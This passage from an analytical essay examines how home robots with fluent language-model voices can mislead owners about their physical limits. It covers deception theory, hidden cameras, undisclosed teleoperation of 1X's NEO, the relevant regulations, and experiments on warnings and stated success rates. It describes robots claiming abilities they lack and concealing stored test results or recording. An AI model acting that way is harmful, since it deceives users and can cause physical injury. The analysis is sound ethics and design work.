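| External state deception | The world outside the robot | It says the tea is on the table when the mug is on the floor |
| Superficial state deception | An ability or inner state that it lacks | It says it can hand over hot tea safely |
| Hidden state deception | An ability or inner state that it has | It turns its head away while another camera keeps recording |

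(Each example would also have to serve an ulterior end to meet his definition.)

A fluent robot with a weak body will mostly mislead people about abilities it lacks. Danaher considers this the least worrying kind of deception, and in most cases would not call it deception at all. His argument is mainly about feelings. Critics such as the sociologist Sherry Turkle object that a robot that acts affectionately is faking something. Danaher replies that people can only judge each other's feelings by behaviour, so a robot that behaves affectionately in a complete and consistent way should be judged the same way. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), by contrast, call it inherently deceptive for a system to claim intentions or express emotions in the first person.

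Judging the promise about the tea doesn't require settling that dispute, because people can observe whether a robot can hand its owner a mug, even if it may be impossible to observe whether it loves her. Danaher says that painted eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see, and that people should check whether the rest of its behaviour fits. A robot that says it can serve tea but spills nine mugs in ten fails that check, so his tolerance of simulated affection doesn't extend to false promises about what its arm can do. On the first day, however, the owner has heard the robot talk but hasn't seen it carry anything, and she could scald herself by checking.

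Danaher thinks hidden abilities are much more serious. He calls it betrayal when a robot sold as a companion shares its owner's daily life while secretly working against her interests. He does not apply this to every machine. A robot barista, he says, might never have such a relationship with anyone.

Misleading users about a weak arm could fall into this more serious category too. Suppose the robot's software stores the arm's poor test result for hot drinks, but the manufacturer has set up the persona never to mention it. The robot then claims an ability it lacks and also conceals information it has. Danaher doesn't discuss this case, but his definition seems to fit it.

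### Dishonest anthropomorphism

Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, classify the ways humanlike features can mislead people about what a robot is doing. They call this dishonest anthropomorphism, and build on a law article by Margot Kaminski and colleagues, who imagined a robot that looks away from its user while a hidden camera films her. As Danaher summarises their argument, people automatically form expectations based on humanlike features, and a robot can easily violate them. For example, a person assumes that a robot's eyes see what human eyes see, but the robot may also see in infrared.

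Real robots already have features that can mislead users, though not necessarily for bad reasons. *On depicting social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) points out that the small humanoid NAO has eyes on its face but sees through cameras in its forehead and mouth. Someone who covered its eyes for privacy would leave both cameras working.

*Block that metaphor* (2018), a column about an early draft of Leong and Selinger's paper, describes the draft's aim as helping designers build home robots that are less likely to harm people. The column also describes a robot as a projection of its manufacturer into people's personal space, which rightly places responsibility on the manufacturer.

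Danaher argues that Leong and Selinger confuse abilities a robot hides with abilities it only appears to have. The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different remedies. With a warning light beside the camera, the owner can see that the robot is recording, but not that it can't carry tea without dropping it.

The home robot's most humanlike feature is its voice. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest calling it anthropomorphism when users perceive human qualities in a robot and anthropomimesis when developers design humanlike features into it. An owner who imagines that her silent vacuum cleaner is cross with her is responsible for that impression, but a manufacturer that gives a robot a warm, assured voice shares responsibility for what people infer from the voice.

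### Is fluent speech itself misleading?

One could argue that a manufacturer misleads people simply by giving a physically limited robot a fluent voice. The argument is that fluent speech invites people to believe the body is capable, that this belief is false, and that the designer could have foreseen this mistake.

There is only thin evidence that fluent speech leads people to believe a robot can act as well as it talks. Cha and colleagues' kitchen videos showed only a small effect of speech and did not use a language model. There is evidence that people make a narrower inference. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) cites Fischer's earlier finding that people expect a robot to understand more complex instructions if it produces complex instructions itself. That expectation is usually correct when the robot uses a modern language model.

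The objection to an explicit promise does not depend on this premise. The words "I can hand you your tea safely" would lead a user to believe that the arm can do so even if the robot said them in a flat, robotic voice. The case for calling a robot dishonest is therefore much stronger when it rests on what the robot says than on how well it speaks.

**The belief is false.** Whether a user's belief is false depends on the task. The owner of the home robot is nearly right about the cup but badly wrong about the tea. Updates can also change the answer, since an expectation too high for one version may be about right for the next. Anyone who accuses a manufacturer of misleading people therefore needs a success rate for a named task.

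**The designer could have foreseen it.** Researchers, including Malle and colleagues in 2020, have warned about such inferences for years. A manufacturer could reasonably reply that the measured effect is small, but it can check for itself by testing the arm and surveying its customers. If customers' estimates of the arm's abilities are far above the test results, the manufacturer knows that they are wrong and by how much.

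Even if all three premises were true, they would establish only that the manufacturer misled people, perhaps through carelessness. Carmakers foresee that some drivers will speed, but that doesn't make a fast car dishonest. Dishonesty requires something more, such as a manufacturer profiting from a false belief it could easily correct. Danaher similarly requires an ulterior end. He suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve, and names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who in Rostand's play woos a woman through letters that another man presents as his own.

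The home robot's fluency benefits its owner as well as the company, because it helps her with her crossword. She seems to gain nothing from a false promise about tea, whereas the manufacturer may gain a sale. Danaher also draws on Isaac and Bridewell, who count reckless disregard for the truth as a form of deception. A promise from a language model that has no information about the robot's arm fits that description well, although it is the company that was reckless in not supplying the information.

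Giving a fluent voice to a robot with limited abilities is not dishonest in itself. A company becomes dishonest when it knows that the robot seems more capable than it is, knows that customers believe this, and leaves the impression uncorrected. A study summarised by Deceptive Patterns found that social robots varied widely in how they communicated their intelligent features, and that consumers held a wide range of views about what the robots could do.

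### Does it help to know that the character is fictional?

Perhaps nobody is deceived, because everyone knows the robot's character is made up. Clark and Fischer argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as they treat a ventriloquist's dummy. People distinguish the machine itself, the machine seen as a prop, and the character the prop depicts. They play along with the character while knowing they are facing a machine.

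This explains some puzzling behaviour. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said it had feelings, yet 89% said a person could sell it. Both answers make sense if the character has the feelings and the machine is what can be sold. Owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO wrote online about its moods, but 75% of their posts also contained words such as "battery" or "toy". When a serving robot without arms said "Cheers!" to a woman in Denmark, she raised her glass and laughed, apparently untroubled that it couldn't raise one.

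Some of the critics to whom Clark and Fischer reply think that people treat robots as real social agents. Rueben (2023) doubts that people are always aware of treating a robot as a depiction. If they aren't, what they report about it may be unreliable. People also vary in how willing they are to play along. When robots greeted people in three settings, 97%, 78% and 40% returned the greeting.

If Clark and Fischer are right, knowing that the character is fictional would correct some beliefs about the robot but not others. When the home robot says, "I'd love to bring your tea," its owner can treat the love as pretence, as she would with a puppet. But she has no reason to treat the tea as pretence, because the mug and the tea are real, unlike the props in a play.

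Clark and Fischer point out that a depicted character can do real things when the objects around it are real. When the humanoid robot Asimo kicks a football to someone, the ball really moves. People can know that Asimo's character is invented without knowing how hard the machine can kick. Clark and Fischer also say that capacities are the hardest features of a robot to infer. People watching a puppet at least know that a human hand does the lifting, but a robot's controls are hidden.

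*How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) discusses the illusions created by speaking machines in terms of stage magic and performance. The comparison helps explain why a robot's display of feelings may not be dishonest, since an audience at a magic show has agreed to be fooled. But users also act on what a robot tells them, and they need that information to be true, just as a volunteer on stage needs to be told truthfully where to stand.

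The illusion can also break. In their reply, Clark and Fischer say that people stay immersed in a character until they notice something inconsistent, and then their attention shifts to the physical object. If a robot dropped a mug of tea, its owner would probably start thinking about the gripper instead of the personality, but too late to prevent the spill.

Researchers could easily test whether people distinguish the character from the machine when they judge physical skill. They could ask half of a group whether "Robbie" can carry a full pan and the other half whether this machine's gripper can hold one. If the answers were the same, knowing that Robbie is fictional would not be protecting people from misjudging the machine. Kahn and colleagues' results don't show whether people make this distinction, because all 40 of their questions called the robot Robovie, which could mean the character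 or the machine.

### When a person is working the robot

Teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance, makes it harder to judge whether a robot's self-presentation is dishonest, because a robot with the same name and voice may run its own program at one time and be controlled by a stranger at another.

If nobody tells the owner that a human operator is connected, the robot misleads her in two ways. She doesn't know that a person can see her home through its cameras, and the robot appears to have a skill that its program lacks. Telling her about the operator corrects the first misunderstanding, but the second remains unless she also learns that the program can't do the job alone.

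When a robot is controlled sometimes by a program and sometimes by a human operator, the program's ability is hard to judge from experience. Suppose the program folds a shirt properly 40 times in 100, an operator does so 95 times in 100, and each does half the folding. A user who doesn't know which is in control will see the robot succeed about 68 times in 100. If she expects the same when the program works alone, she will overestimate its success rate by about 28 percentage points, even if she has counted correctly.

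People already deal with distant workers who speak for somebody else. Clark once rang a hotel in Long Beach, California, and discovered that the woman taking the booking was in South Dakota. He lost nothing, because he only needed to know whether there was a room. The owner of a home robot has more at stake, because she might dress or talk differently if she knew that a human operator was watching. If the operator broke a vase, though, the owner would presumably complain to the company, just as she would if the program had broken it.

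### What 1X tells the owner of a NEO

NEO is a humanoid home robot made by 1X, a company founded in Norway. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X's launch statement of 28 October, calls it the "most capable humanoid on earth" and says that it converses through a built-in large language model. NEO was to open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. Owners could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through any chore it didn't yet know.

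At launch, 1X's order page, *NEO*, was more modest. It promised early owners "basic autonomy" and said that for complex tasks an expert could "remotely supervise its actions" at scheduled times.

Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO, which put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded her sweater and fetched water from the fridge. The Russian magazine Компьютерра (2026), in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры*, reports that a company operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO during all of these tasks, and that the robot did almost nothing by itself in that session. "Guide" and "supervise" understate the operator's role, and a buyer who read that an expert would supervise NEO might well imagine a robot that works while a person watches.

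1X has not hidden the operators, however. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that people would do most of the work remotely at first, and that anyone who pre-ordered would have to agree to let operators see into their home, according to The Jerusalem Post. Owners choose the task and the time in an app. Ynetnews' *NEO* adds that owners can also bar operators from certain rooms and have people's faces blurred. The robot's ears light up blue when an operator takes over, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

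An owner should therefore know about the operator before she buys, when she books a session and during it. This is much better than secrecy, but an owner who accepts the launch statement's invitation to schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home will not see the blue light while she is out. A visitor may see it without knowing what it means. The terms are also hard to reconcile. Børnich presented access to the home as a condition of buying early because the company needs the data, but 1X's FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, tells owners that they can opt out of helping to improve NEO.

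1X has told buyers less about what the robot can do on its own. According to its specifications, NEO can lift 154 pounds and carry 55, with an arm payload of 18 (about 70, 25 and 8 kilograms). The specifications give no success rate for any chore. They don't mention heat either, although Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports Børnich as saying that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. An owner who had read only the specifications could reasonably ask it to bring her a hot drink.

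In 2026, OODA Loop noted that 1X still had not said which functions would be fully autonomous at launch. Contrary Research's *1X* reports that the company has since begun delivering to consumers. NEO has probably improved since Stern's session. Its newer hands have touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026) argues in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

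Other manufacturers also leave it unclear whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, one was partly labelled and five didn't say. The tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check. A robot in an unlabelled video may have been acting autonomously, but viewers can't tell.

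An opinion piece in The Robot Report proposes that 1X present NEO more candidly, as a platform that lets people work remotely in other people's homes. Buyers would then know they were paying for a human's skill. They would still need a list of the chores NEO can do without an operator, especially if the company gradually replaces the operators.

### What the rules require

The relevant rules are mostly about whether people know they are dealing with an AI, and much less about whether they know what its body can do.

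| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Covers AI status? | Covers physical ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Binding since 2 August 2026 | Yes | No |
| IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems | Voluntary, adopted in 2021 | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models | Published on 22 January 2026 and used in training | Yes | Only through general rules on honesty |
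| Consumer law in the EU and the US | Binding, and much older than language models | Where it affects a buyer's decision | Yes, for sales claims |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when they first interact with it. The requirement does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, an exception that may cover a talking robot on wheels. A manufacturer could comply fully and still sell a robot that says it can serve tea but spills it. Article 50 also does not require companies to tell users when a person has taken over the robot, so it would not by itself require anything like NEO's blue light. The Act does require instructions for "high-risk" systems to describe their accuracy and limits, but those duties do not yet apply to AI built into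 products such as machinery, and a home robot might not count as high-risk.

The IEEE standard comes closer to covering physical ability. It sets out levels of transparency for different groups. For users, the lowest level above zero calls for information about how the system works, with examples of what it will do in particular situations. At higher levels, the user can ask the system why it just did something or what it would do in a given case. An owner could ask what the robot would do if she requested hot tea. The answer "I would pick up the mug and bring it to you" might satisfy the standard even if it left out how often the robot succeeds.

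Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access Claude models, including any used in a robot. A company that builds on Claude may give it a persona with a different name and personality, but the model must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude should also avoid creating false impressions, be open about how confident it is, and tell users what it can't help with. Fiction and role-play are exempt because nobody takes the words as a sincere claim. A promise to hand over tea is a sincere claim even when a persona makes it, so the honesty rules should apply. But they cover what the model asserts given what it knows, so a model that has never received the arm's test results can follow them and still be wrong about the tea.

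Consumer law applies most directly to claims about what a robot's body can do. EU law bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, including its fitness for purpose and the results a buyer can expect. In the US, where 1X is selling NEO first, the Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive. If a manufacturer advertised that its robot serves hot drinks and the robot spilled nine in ten, the advertisement could be illegal under either system. It is less clear how these laws would treat a promise that the robot's language model generates a month after the sale and that nobody at the company wrote or approved.

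## Which ways of showing a robot's limits work?

Warnings, apologies and visible struggling can all make people think better of a robot that fails. An owner also needs to know which tasks the robot will fail at, and the main experiments did not measure whether these methods help with that. The most useful method is probably for the robot to respond to a request with its success rate at that specific task, the reason it might fail and an alternative, but the evidence comes from experiments that tested these parts separately.

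### Setting expectations low before use

A manufacturer can lower expectations in its advertising, in the manual or in the robot's first words to a new owner. Lower expectations should shrink or reverse a negative adaptation gap. Suppose the owner of the invented home robot expects it to lift her pan 80 times in 100, then lowers her estimate to 40 after a few attempts. Her gap is −40 points. If the manufacturer had told her to expect 30, the same attempts would have pleasantly surprised her, leaving a gap of +10 points.

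*Judging a bot by its cover* (Paepcke and Takayama, 2010) found that people led to expect little of a robot were less disappointed afterwards and thought it more competent than people led to expect a lot. The study involved 24 people and two robot pets, the toy dinosaur Pleo and Sony's AIBO, and it confirmed that what people were told changed their initial beliefs about the robot's abilities. If low expectations were self-fulfilling, for example because people who expected little noticed mainly the robot's mistakes, the low-expectation group should have thought the robot less competent.

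The experiment had four combinations of robot and expectation, with only about six people in each. It is still a better test of disappointment than Komatsu and Yamada's coin game, because the researchers set people's expectations themselves. But a robot pet has no household tasks to fail at, and a higher competence rating is not necessarily more accurate.

Designers can also set expectations too low, and Dennler, Ruan and colleagues warn in *MUFaSAA Dataset* that people then expect the robot to be useless. A leaflet that tells buyers to expect little of the arm would lower the owner's expectations for the cup as well as for the pan. Pagliarani and colleagues note that commercial incentives reward perceived capability, which gives manufacturers another reason not to understate what a robot can do.

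### Warning before a failure and making amends afterwards

A robot can warn about one task just before it starts, instead of lowering expectations of everything. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues tested this online with 317 people in *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (2010). Each person watched a short video of a real robot carrying an object, then read a story in which Chris, who has a knee injury, asks the robot for a can of Coke. In most versions of the story, the robot brings a Sprite.

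In half of the versions with a mistake, the robot had warned Chris that "it might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas". After the mistake, it said only "OK", apologised, offered the drink for free, or offered to go back and try again. Participants then used five-point scales to rate the robot and guess how satisfied Chris would be.

When the robot brought the wrong drink and made no amends, its competence was rated 3.01, compared with 4.01 when it brought the right one, and trust was 2.86 instead of 3.81. Among robots that made the mistake, a warning raised competence from 3.03 to 3.27 and trust from 2.73 to 3.01, recovering roughly a quarter of each drop. The warning had much less effect on ratings of the service. The mistake had lowered Chris's estimated satisfaction by about 2.5 points, and the warning raised it only from 2.33 to 2.52, which was not quite significant. The paper also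 marks a rise of 0.08 in the quality of the service as significant, but that is smaller than the standard error of either average.

The experiment can't show whether a warning does harm when the robot succeeds, because the robot never gave one in the versions where it brought the right drink. An owner who hears a warning before each of the 85 cups in 100 that arrive safely might think less of the robot or get tired of the warnings. The versions with a warning also described the robot as confused when it looked at the cans, so some of the benefit may have come from that explanation.

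The ways of making amends had different effects.

| Rating after the wrong drink | "OK" | Apology | Free drink | Offer to try again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris's satisfaction | 2.16 | 2.46 | 2.68 | 2.36 |
| Chris's willingness to use the service again | 2.66 | 3.06 | 2.99 | 3.12 |
| Robot's competence | 2.99 | 3.27 | 3.16 | 3.20 |
| Trust in the robot | 2.84 | 3.01 | 2.85 | 2.79 |

Compared with "OK", only the free drink significantly raised satisfaction. The apology and the offer to try again both significantly raised willingness to return. None of them significantly changed trust.

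The apology was also the only one that made the robot seem significantly more competent, although the robot had made the same mistake. That is good for a manufacturer but may be bad for an owner who ought to be losing trust in the arm. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that an expressive apology during construction-style tasks made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their beliefs about the robot's reliability and capability. If a robot spills nine hot drinks in ten, it is better for an apology to restore trust only partly.

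People also differ in what they want from a robot that has made a mistake. In Lee and colleagues' study, people who value a good relationship with a waiter responded best to the apology, while those who care more about efficient service preferred the free drink. The researchers suggest that a robot could tell the two groups apart by whether a person greets it. A robot with a language model could easily adapt its apologies in this way, but it might then be even better at keeping trust that it ought to lose.

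With a pan of boiling water, a robot's offer of help is more useful before the attempt than after it, because offering to try again does little good once the water has spilled.

### Matching the voice to the robot's weakest part

Moore admits that his rule about the least capable component, which would give robots robotic voices, is unpopular. People often object that users get used to any voice. He replies that this takes long exposure, while the first encounter affects whether users return to the machine.

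He later helped test the idea. In *Freedom comes at a cost?* (Huang and Moore, 2024), 52 people each had three conversations with Furhat, the talking robot head. Furhat had an adult's face and voice, a child's face and voice, or a mechanical face with a voice like a Dalek, the robotic villain from *Doctor Who*. In each conversation, it answered science questions, told jokes or hosted a quiz. People rated it from 1 to 5 after it introduced itself and again after the conversation.

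Face and voice affected how warm the robot seemed at first, with the child version scoring 3.37, the adult 2.60 and the machine 2.06. Neither had a significant effect on first impressions of competence or trust, or on any of the main ratings after the conversation. In all three roles, the mechanical version had the highest first rating for competence, although the differences could easily be due to chance. This fits poorly with the rule, which assumes that a robotic voice lowers people's expectations of what a machine can do.

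One result does favour the rule. People's first impressions of the mechanical version changed least during the conversation. Averaged over five ratings, including trust and competence, its score rose by 0.02, while the child-like version's fell by 0.25 and the adult version's by 0.17. But the child-like version started with a high warmth score, so its rating had more room to drop, and the paper does not test whether the changes differed significantly. The analysis also treats three conversations with one person as if they came from three people. Furhat has no arms, and the researchers deliberately left out physical tasks.

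*Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human Robot Cooperation* (Goetz, Kiesler and Powers, 2003) tested a related idea, that a robot's looks and manner should suit its job. According to a university wiki's summary of the paper, people exercised for 53 seconds when a serious robot told them to and 25 seconds when a playful one did. The match made people more obedient, but not necessarily better judges of the robot. A serious manner could also persuade an owner to follow bad instructions.

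Wzietek, Siebert and Roesler (2024), in *Imagination vs. Reality*, asked people which of three robots they would prefer to serve ice cream. Of 63 people who only imagined the scene, 46 chose a plain industrial arm, 13 a moderately humanlike robot and four a very humanlike one. Of 65 customers who had just bought ice cream from an industrial arm at a Swedish café, 46 chose the arm, 16 the moderately humanlike robot and three the very humanlike one. People evidently don't insist on a humanlike robot for a job that mainly involves picking things up and putting them down. But they chose from pictures, so the study did not test the effect of voices, and preferring an arm does not show that people judge its abilities correctly.

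Imagined encounters like the one with Chris may predict some reactions to real robots but not others. In the same study, the two groups agreed about the kind of robot, but only 18 of the 63 people who imagined the scene preferred a robot to a human server, compared with 36 of the 65 real customers. Customers who visit a robot café probably like robots more to begin with.

Matching also has practical drawbacks. A robot whose speech is as limited as its arm can't help with train times or a crossword, so its owner loses the conversation, which is what the robot does best. The limited speech may also give her little protection, since people seem to judge robots mainly by whether they succeed, as viewers of Cha and colleagues' kitchen videos did. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, trust rose quickly when the robot succeeded and dropped sharply when it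 failed.

A manufacturer would probably do better to keep the robot's good conversation and change what it says when someone asks it to do something physical. A supporter of the rule could fairly object that the voice matters most before the owner has seen the arm do anything, and that even a first attempt with hot tea is dangerous. But Huang and Moore's results on first impressions don't suggest that a mechanical voice would lower her expectations.

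### Letting movement show the limit

A robot can also show that a task is beyond it by how it moves. It could simply try and fail, but a failed attempt can be hard to interpret. If a robot reaches for a shelf, touches it and stops, it might be trying to push the shelf or feel its surface, or its software might have crashed. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, developed a method for generating movements that show both what the robot is trying to do and why it can't.

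Their method works for tasks in which the gripper gets stuck at some point, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy. The gripper stays where it is, and the rest of the robot imitates the movement that the gripper would have made. If the gripper should have gone up, the elbow goes up, so the robot seems to heave at the cup. The software searches for the smooth, collision-free movement that scores best on

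Σ |m| |g| (cos θ)^k

Here g is the movement that the gripper would have made, m is the movement of another part of the robot, and θ is the angle between them. The sum covers the elbow, the shoulder and the base. Large movements score well because people notice them, and a higher k makes direction matter more. The researchers set k to 3 for their user studies. With that value, if the gripper should have risen, an elbow that rises straight up gets the full score, and one that moves the same distance at 60 degrees to the vertical gets an eighth of that (0.5 to the power 3).

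In preliminary studies with 60 people each, viewers preferred a fast heave with a slower return, and preferred three heaves to one. In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the new movements, and half saw the best existing automatic method, in which the robot repeatedly backs away from the point where it got stuck and returns to it.

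With the new movements, 95% of people identified the robot's goal from four options, compared with 60% with the older method. The improvement was largest for pushing a shelf. Lifting a cup was fairly clear with both methods, because a robot reaching for a cup is probably trying to lift it.

The owner of the home robot asked for the pan, so she already knows the goal. She needs to know why the robot failed, and the movements helped less with that. When people ranked five possible causes, the average position of the correct one improved from 3.02 to 1.98. One of the other four was that the robot was not strong enough, which the method cannot distinguish from the object being too heavy. The owner may trust the robot with another pan if she thinks this one was too heavy, but probably not if she thinks the arm is too weak.

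People also found the robot with the new movements more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it in future. Kwon and colleagues hope such movements will help people judge what else a robot can do, but they didn't ask participants to predict this. As with the warnings, the movements improved people's opinion of a robot that failed, but the study doesn't show whether that opinion was more accurate.

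The method can't show some problems, such as a slipping gripper or a camera that has mistaken a Sprite for a Coke. The home robot does lift the pan successfully 30 times in 100, and some of the 70 failures may happen when the pan is already in the air. The robot would have to detect the problem and start its mime while the pan was still on the stove. That might be possible for a robot that can sense the load, because calculating the movement takes between half a second and a few seconds.

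A struggling robot may also attract help. Viewers of the new movements wanted to help the robot more. That is useful when the robot is pushing a shelf, but an owner who instinctively reaches for a pan of boiling water while the robot is struggling to move it could get hurt. In a kitchen, the robot should say "Please stand back" before it tries anything.

Movement can also express doubt before an attempt. Takayama, Dooley and Ju borrowed two techniques from animation, making a robot show forethought before it acted and react to its success or failure afterwards. They wanted people to be able to predict what the robot would do next. A home robot could look at the pan, pause and turn to its owner before touching the handle, giving her time to say no.

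### Planned first sessions

All of these methods leave the owner to discover most of the robot's limits by chance. Pagliarani and colleagues compare this with partly automated cars, whose drivers learn what the car can't do by watching it fail in the first few drives. They propose "capability onboarding", a planned first session in which users experience the robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. The session would show users who overtrust the robot the conditions in which it may fail, and show those who undertrust it what it can do.

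They propose these sessions but don't report testing them. They cite a caregiving study in which one short interaction with a soft gripper significantly raised trust in robots. This suggests that a single session can change how much people trust robots, and that a session of easy successes could do harm by raising trust too far.

A session with one attempt at each task would be unreliable. Suppose the home robot tries once to fetch a cup, once to lift a pan of cold water and once to hand over a mug of cold tea. The owner would see the usual result on all three, a success and then two failures, only about 54% of the time (0.85 × 0.7 × 0.9). Three in ten new owners would see the robot lift the pan and might well conclude that it usually can.

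Showing ten attempts at each task would be more informative, but too tedious for most people's first evening with a robot. The manufacturer could instead show the owner a speeded-up recording of 20 pan lifts from its tests, with the six successes and 14 failures in their original order, and then have the robot make one attempt in her kitchen. The recording would give her a realistic idea of the success rate, and the live attempt could show her what a failure looks like up close.

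The order of successes and failures may also matter. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) uses responses from 326 people who watched videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle in a bin. It examines whether a success affects people's view of the robot differently after a failure, and whether the kind of failure matters.

To test a planned session, researchers could give it to half of a group of new owners and a normal set-up guide to the other half. A week later, they would ask everyone to estimate the robot's success rates on some tasks the session showed and some it left out. If the session improved only the estimates for tasks people had seen, a session for a general-purpose robot would have to be impractically long. Owners would also need a new session, or at least a new recording, after any update that changed the robot's success rates.

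### Stating the success rate

A manufacturer can also simply tell people how often the robot succeeds. People used such figures sensibly in Sheidlower and colleagues' online study, which also compared four kinds of information about a task:

- the robot's estimate of its chance of success
- its estimate of how it would most likely fail
- its record of success at a similar task
- a description of a real failure at a similar task

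Each person judged 16 tasks, one for each possible combination of the four kinds of information, including none. Each kind made people feel significantly better informed. Success rates had a noticeably larger effect than descriptions of failures, but participants also valued the descriptions highly because they learned from them what could go wrong. They wanted both the record and the robot's own estimate. In the researchers' example, a user who knows that a robot may drop a vase while putting it away can stand ready to catch it.

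The "estimates" in this study were actual test results, so they were always accurate. A real robot's estimate for a new task could be badly wrong. Participants also read the information in a box on a screen, often in a form such as "1/5 times, or 20% of the time". They might react differently if a robot told them the same thing in a warm voice during a conversation.

Research on chatbots gives some idea of how users might react when a robot shows its limits. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on a language model. It also cites findings that explanations can make people rely more on AI advice without improving their decisions, and that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. Similarly, if a robot explains why it won't lift a pan, its owner might trust it more because it sounds as if it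 understands its own limits. None of this research involved physical tasks, where the owner can often see whether the robot was right.

### Three answers to a request for help with a pan

The owner is cooking and asks the home robot to help lift a full pan off the stove. The robot could give any of these answers.

- **A confident promise:** "Of course! Let me get that for you."
- **A blanket disclaimer:** "I'm only a robot and I sometimes make mistakes, but I'll do my best."
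- **A specific answer:** "I only manage that about three times in ten, because a full pan is too heavy for my gripper. If you turn off the heat and let it cool, I can bring you a cup to empty it with."

The table shows what she might believe after each answer. The numbers are invented for illustration, on the assumption that the promise doesn't change her original guesses, the disclaimer lowers them all by 20 points, and she believes the specific answer but applies it only to the pan.

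| | Cup | Pan | Hot tea | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 85% | 30% | 10% | |
| Guess after the promise | 90% | 80% | 75% | 40 points |
| Guess after the disclaimer | 70% | 60% | 55% | 30 points |
| Guess after the specific answer | 90% | 30% | 75% | 23 points |

**The promise** should leave her calibration as poor as before, or make it worse if she believes the robot. It should not improve resolution, which is how much her trust varies with the robot's ability, because the robot promises the pan as confidently as the cup. It may also weaken specificity, which is how closely her trust is tied to the right task, by encouraging her to think that an arm that fetches cups can lift anything.

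**The disclaimer** reduces her average error but doesn't improve her decisions. Suppose she considers a failed lift about as bad as a successful one is good, because she is thinking only of the mess. She should then ask for help if she thinks the chance of success is above 50%. Her guess is 60%, so she still asks. Breaking the cup is three times as bad as a success is good, so she should ask for help with it only if she thinks the chance of success is above 75%. Her guess for the cup has dropped from 90% to 70%, so she stops asking for the one thing the robot does well. Her resolution doesn't improve either, since her guesses still span only 15 points while the true rates span 75. Her specificity stays the same because the disclaimer names no task.

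Some evidence suggests that vague disclaimers do little to show people a robot's limits. Huang and Moore's science robot opened by saying that it was by no means perfect but was OK at science and mathematics. People still didn't know what they could ask it. One person resorted to asking for five plus five and felt stupid, and others complained that the robot couldn't answer many of their questions. This disclaimer was about what the robot could discuss, and people may respond differently to one about what its arm can do.

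**The specific answer** should correct her guess for the pan to 30%, and she would then no longer ask the robot to lift it. The spread of her guesses grows from 15 points to 60, much closer to the true 75. But she now thinks the robot is better with hot tea than with pans, when it is worse. An honest answer about one task can therefore leave a more dangerous mistake uncorrected, or even reinforce it, because she may assume that a robot so frank about pans would have mentioned a problem with tea.

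What she learns about other tasks depends on the reason the robot gives. If it says "too heavy for my gripper", she should doubt that it can handle a full bucket, but not a mug. If the real problem is that its arm jerks and spills liquids, and it tells her this, she has reason to doubt it with the tea too. If that lowered her guess for the tea to 40%, her average error would fall to 12 points. The reason has to come from an analysis of the robot's failures, not from the language model's guess.

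Two related papers support giving a reason, although they concern failures that have already happened. In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), non-experts saw a robot fail to pick up and place an object. They chose the right remedy significantly more often when an explanation described the circumstances than when it described only the robot's action. The follow-up, *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), concludes that an explanation should cover both the surroundings and the steps that had already succeeded. For example, a robot that got stuck halfway would say that it had gripped the handle but the pan was too heavy to lift. The follow-up also notes that such explanations do not help everyone.

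Only indirect evidence supports offering an alternative, as the specific answer does. An offer to try again made people think Chris would be more willing to use the robot, but those who cared most about efficiency tended to dislike it, possibly because it meant more work for Chris. Waiting for a pan to cool and emptying it with a cup is also work, but the robot brings cups reliably, so it would at least be offering something it can do.

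### Too many warnings and too little trust

A robot that gave such an answer to every request would soon annoy people. Some of Cha and colleagues' participants found warnings tiresome even in a short video. Huang and Moore's robot often repeated that it hadn't understood, which frustrated people because they learned nothing new from the message. When the robot instead asked for a plain "yes" or "no", they knew what to do, but some disliked the tone, which they found "demanding" or even "threatening".

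Repeated warnings also become less informative. Suppose the owner asks for ten cups, one pan and one hot drink in a day, and the robot attempts all of them. On average, it will fail with 1.5 cups, 0.7 pans and 0.9 drinks. If it warns her all 12 times, a failure follows only 26% of the warnings, and she has good reason to stop listening. If it warns her only about the pan and the drink, a failure follows 80% of them. She gets no warning about one or two broken cups, but those do little harm.

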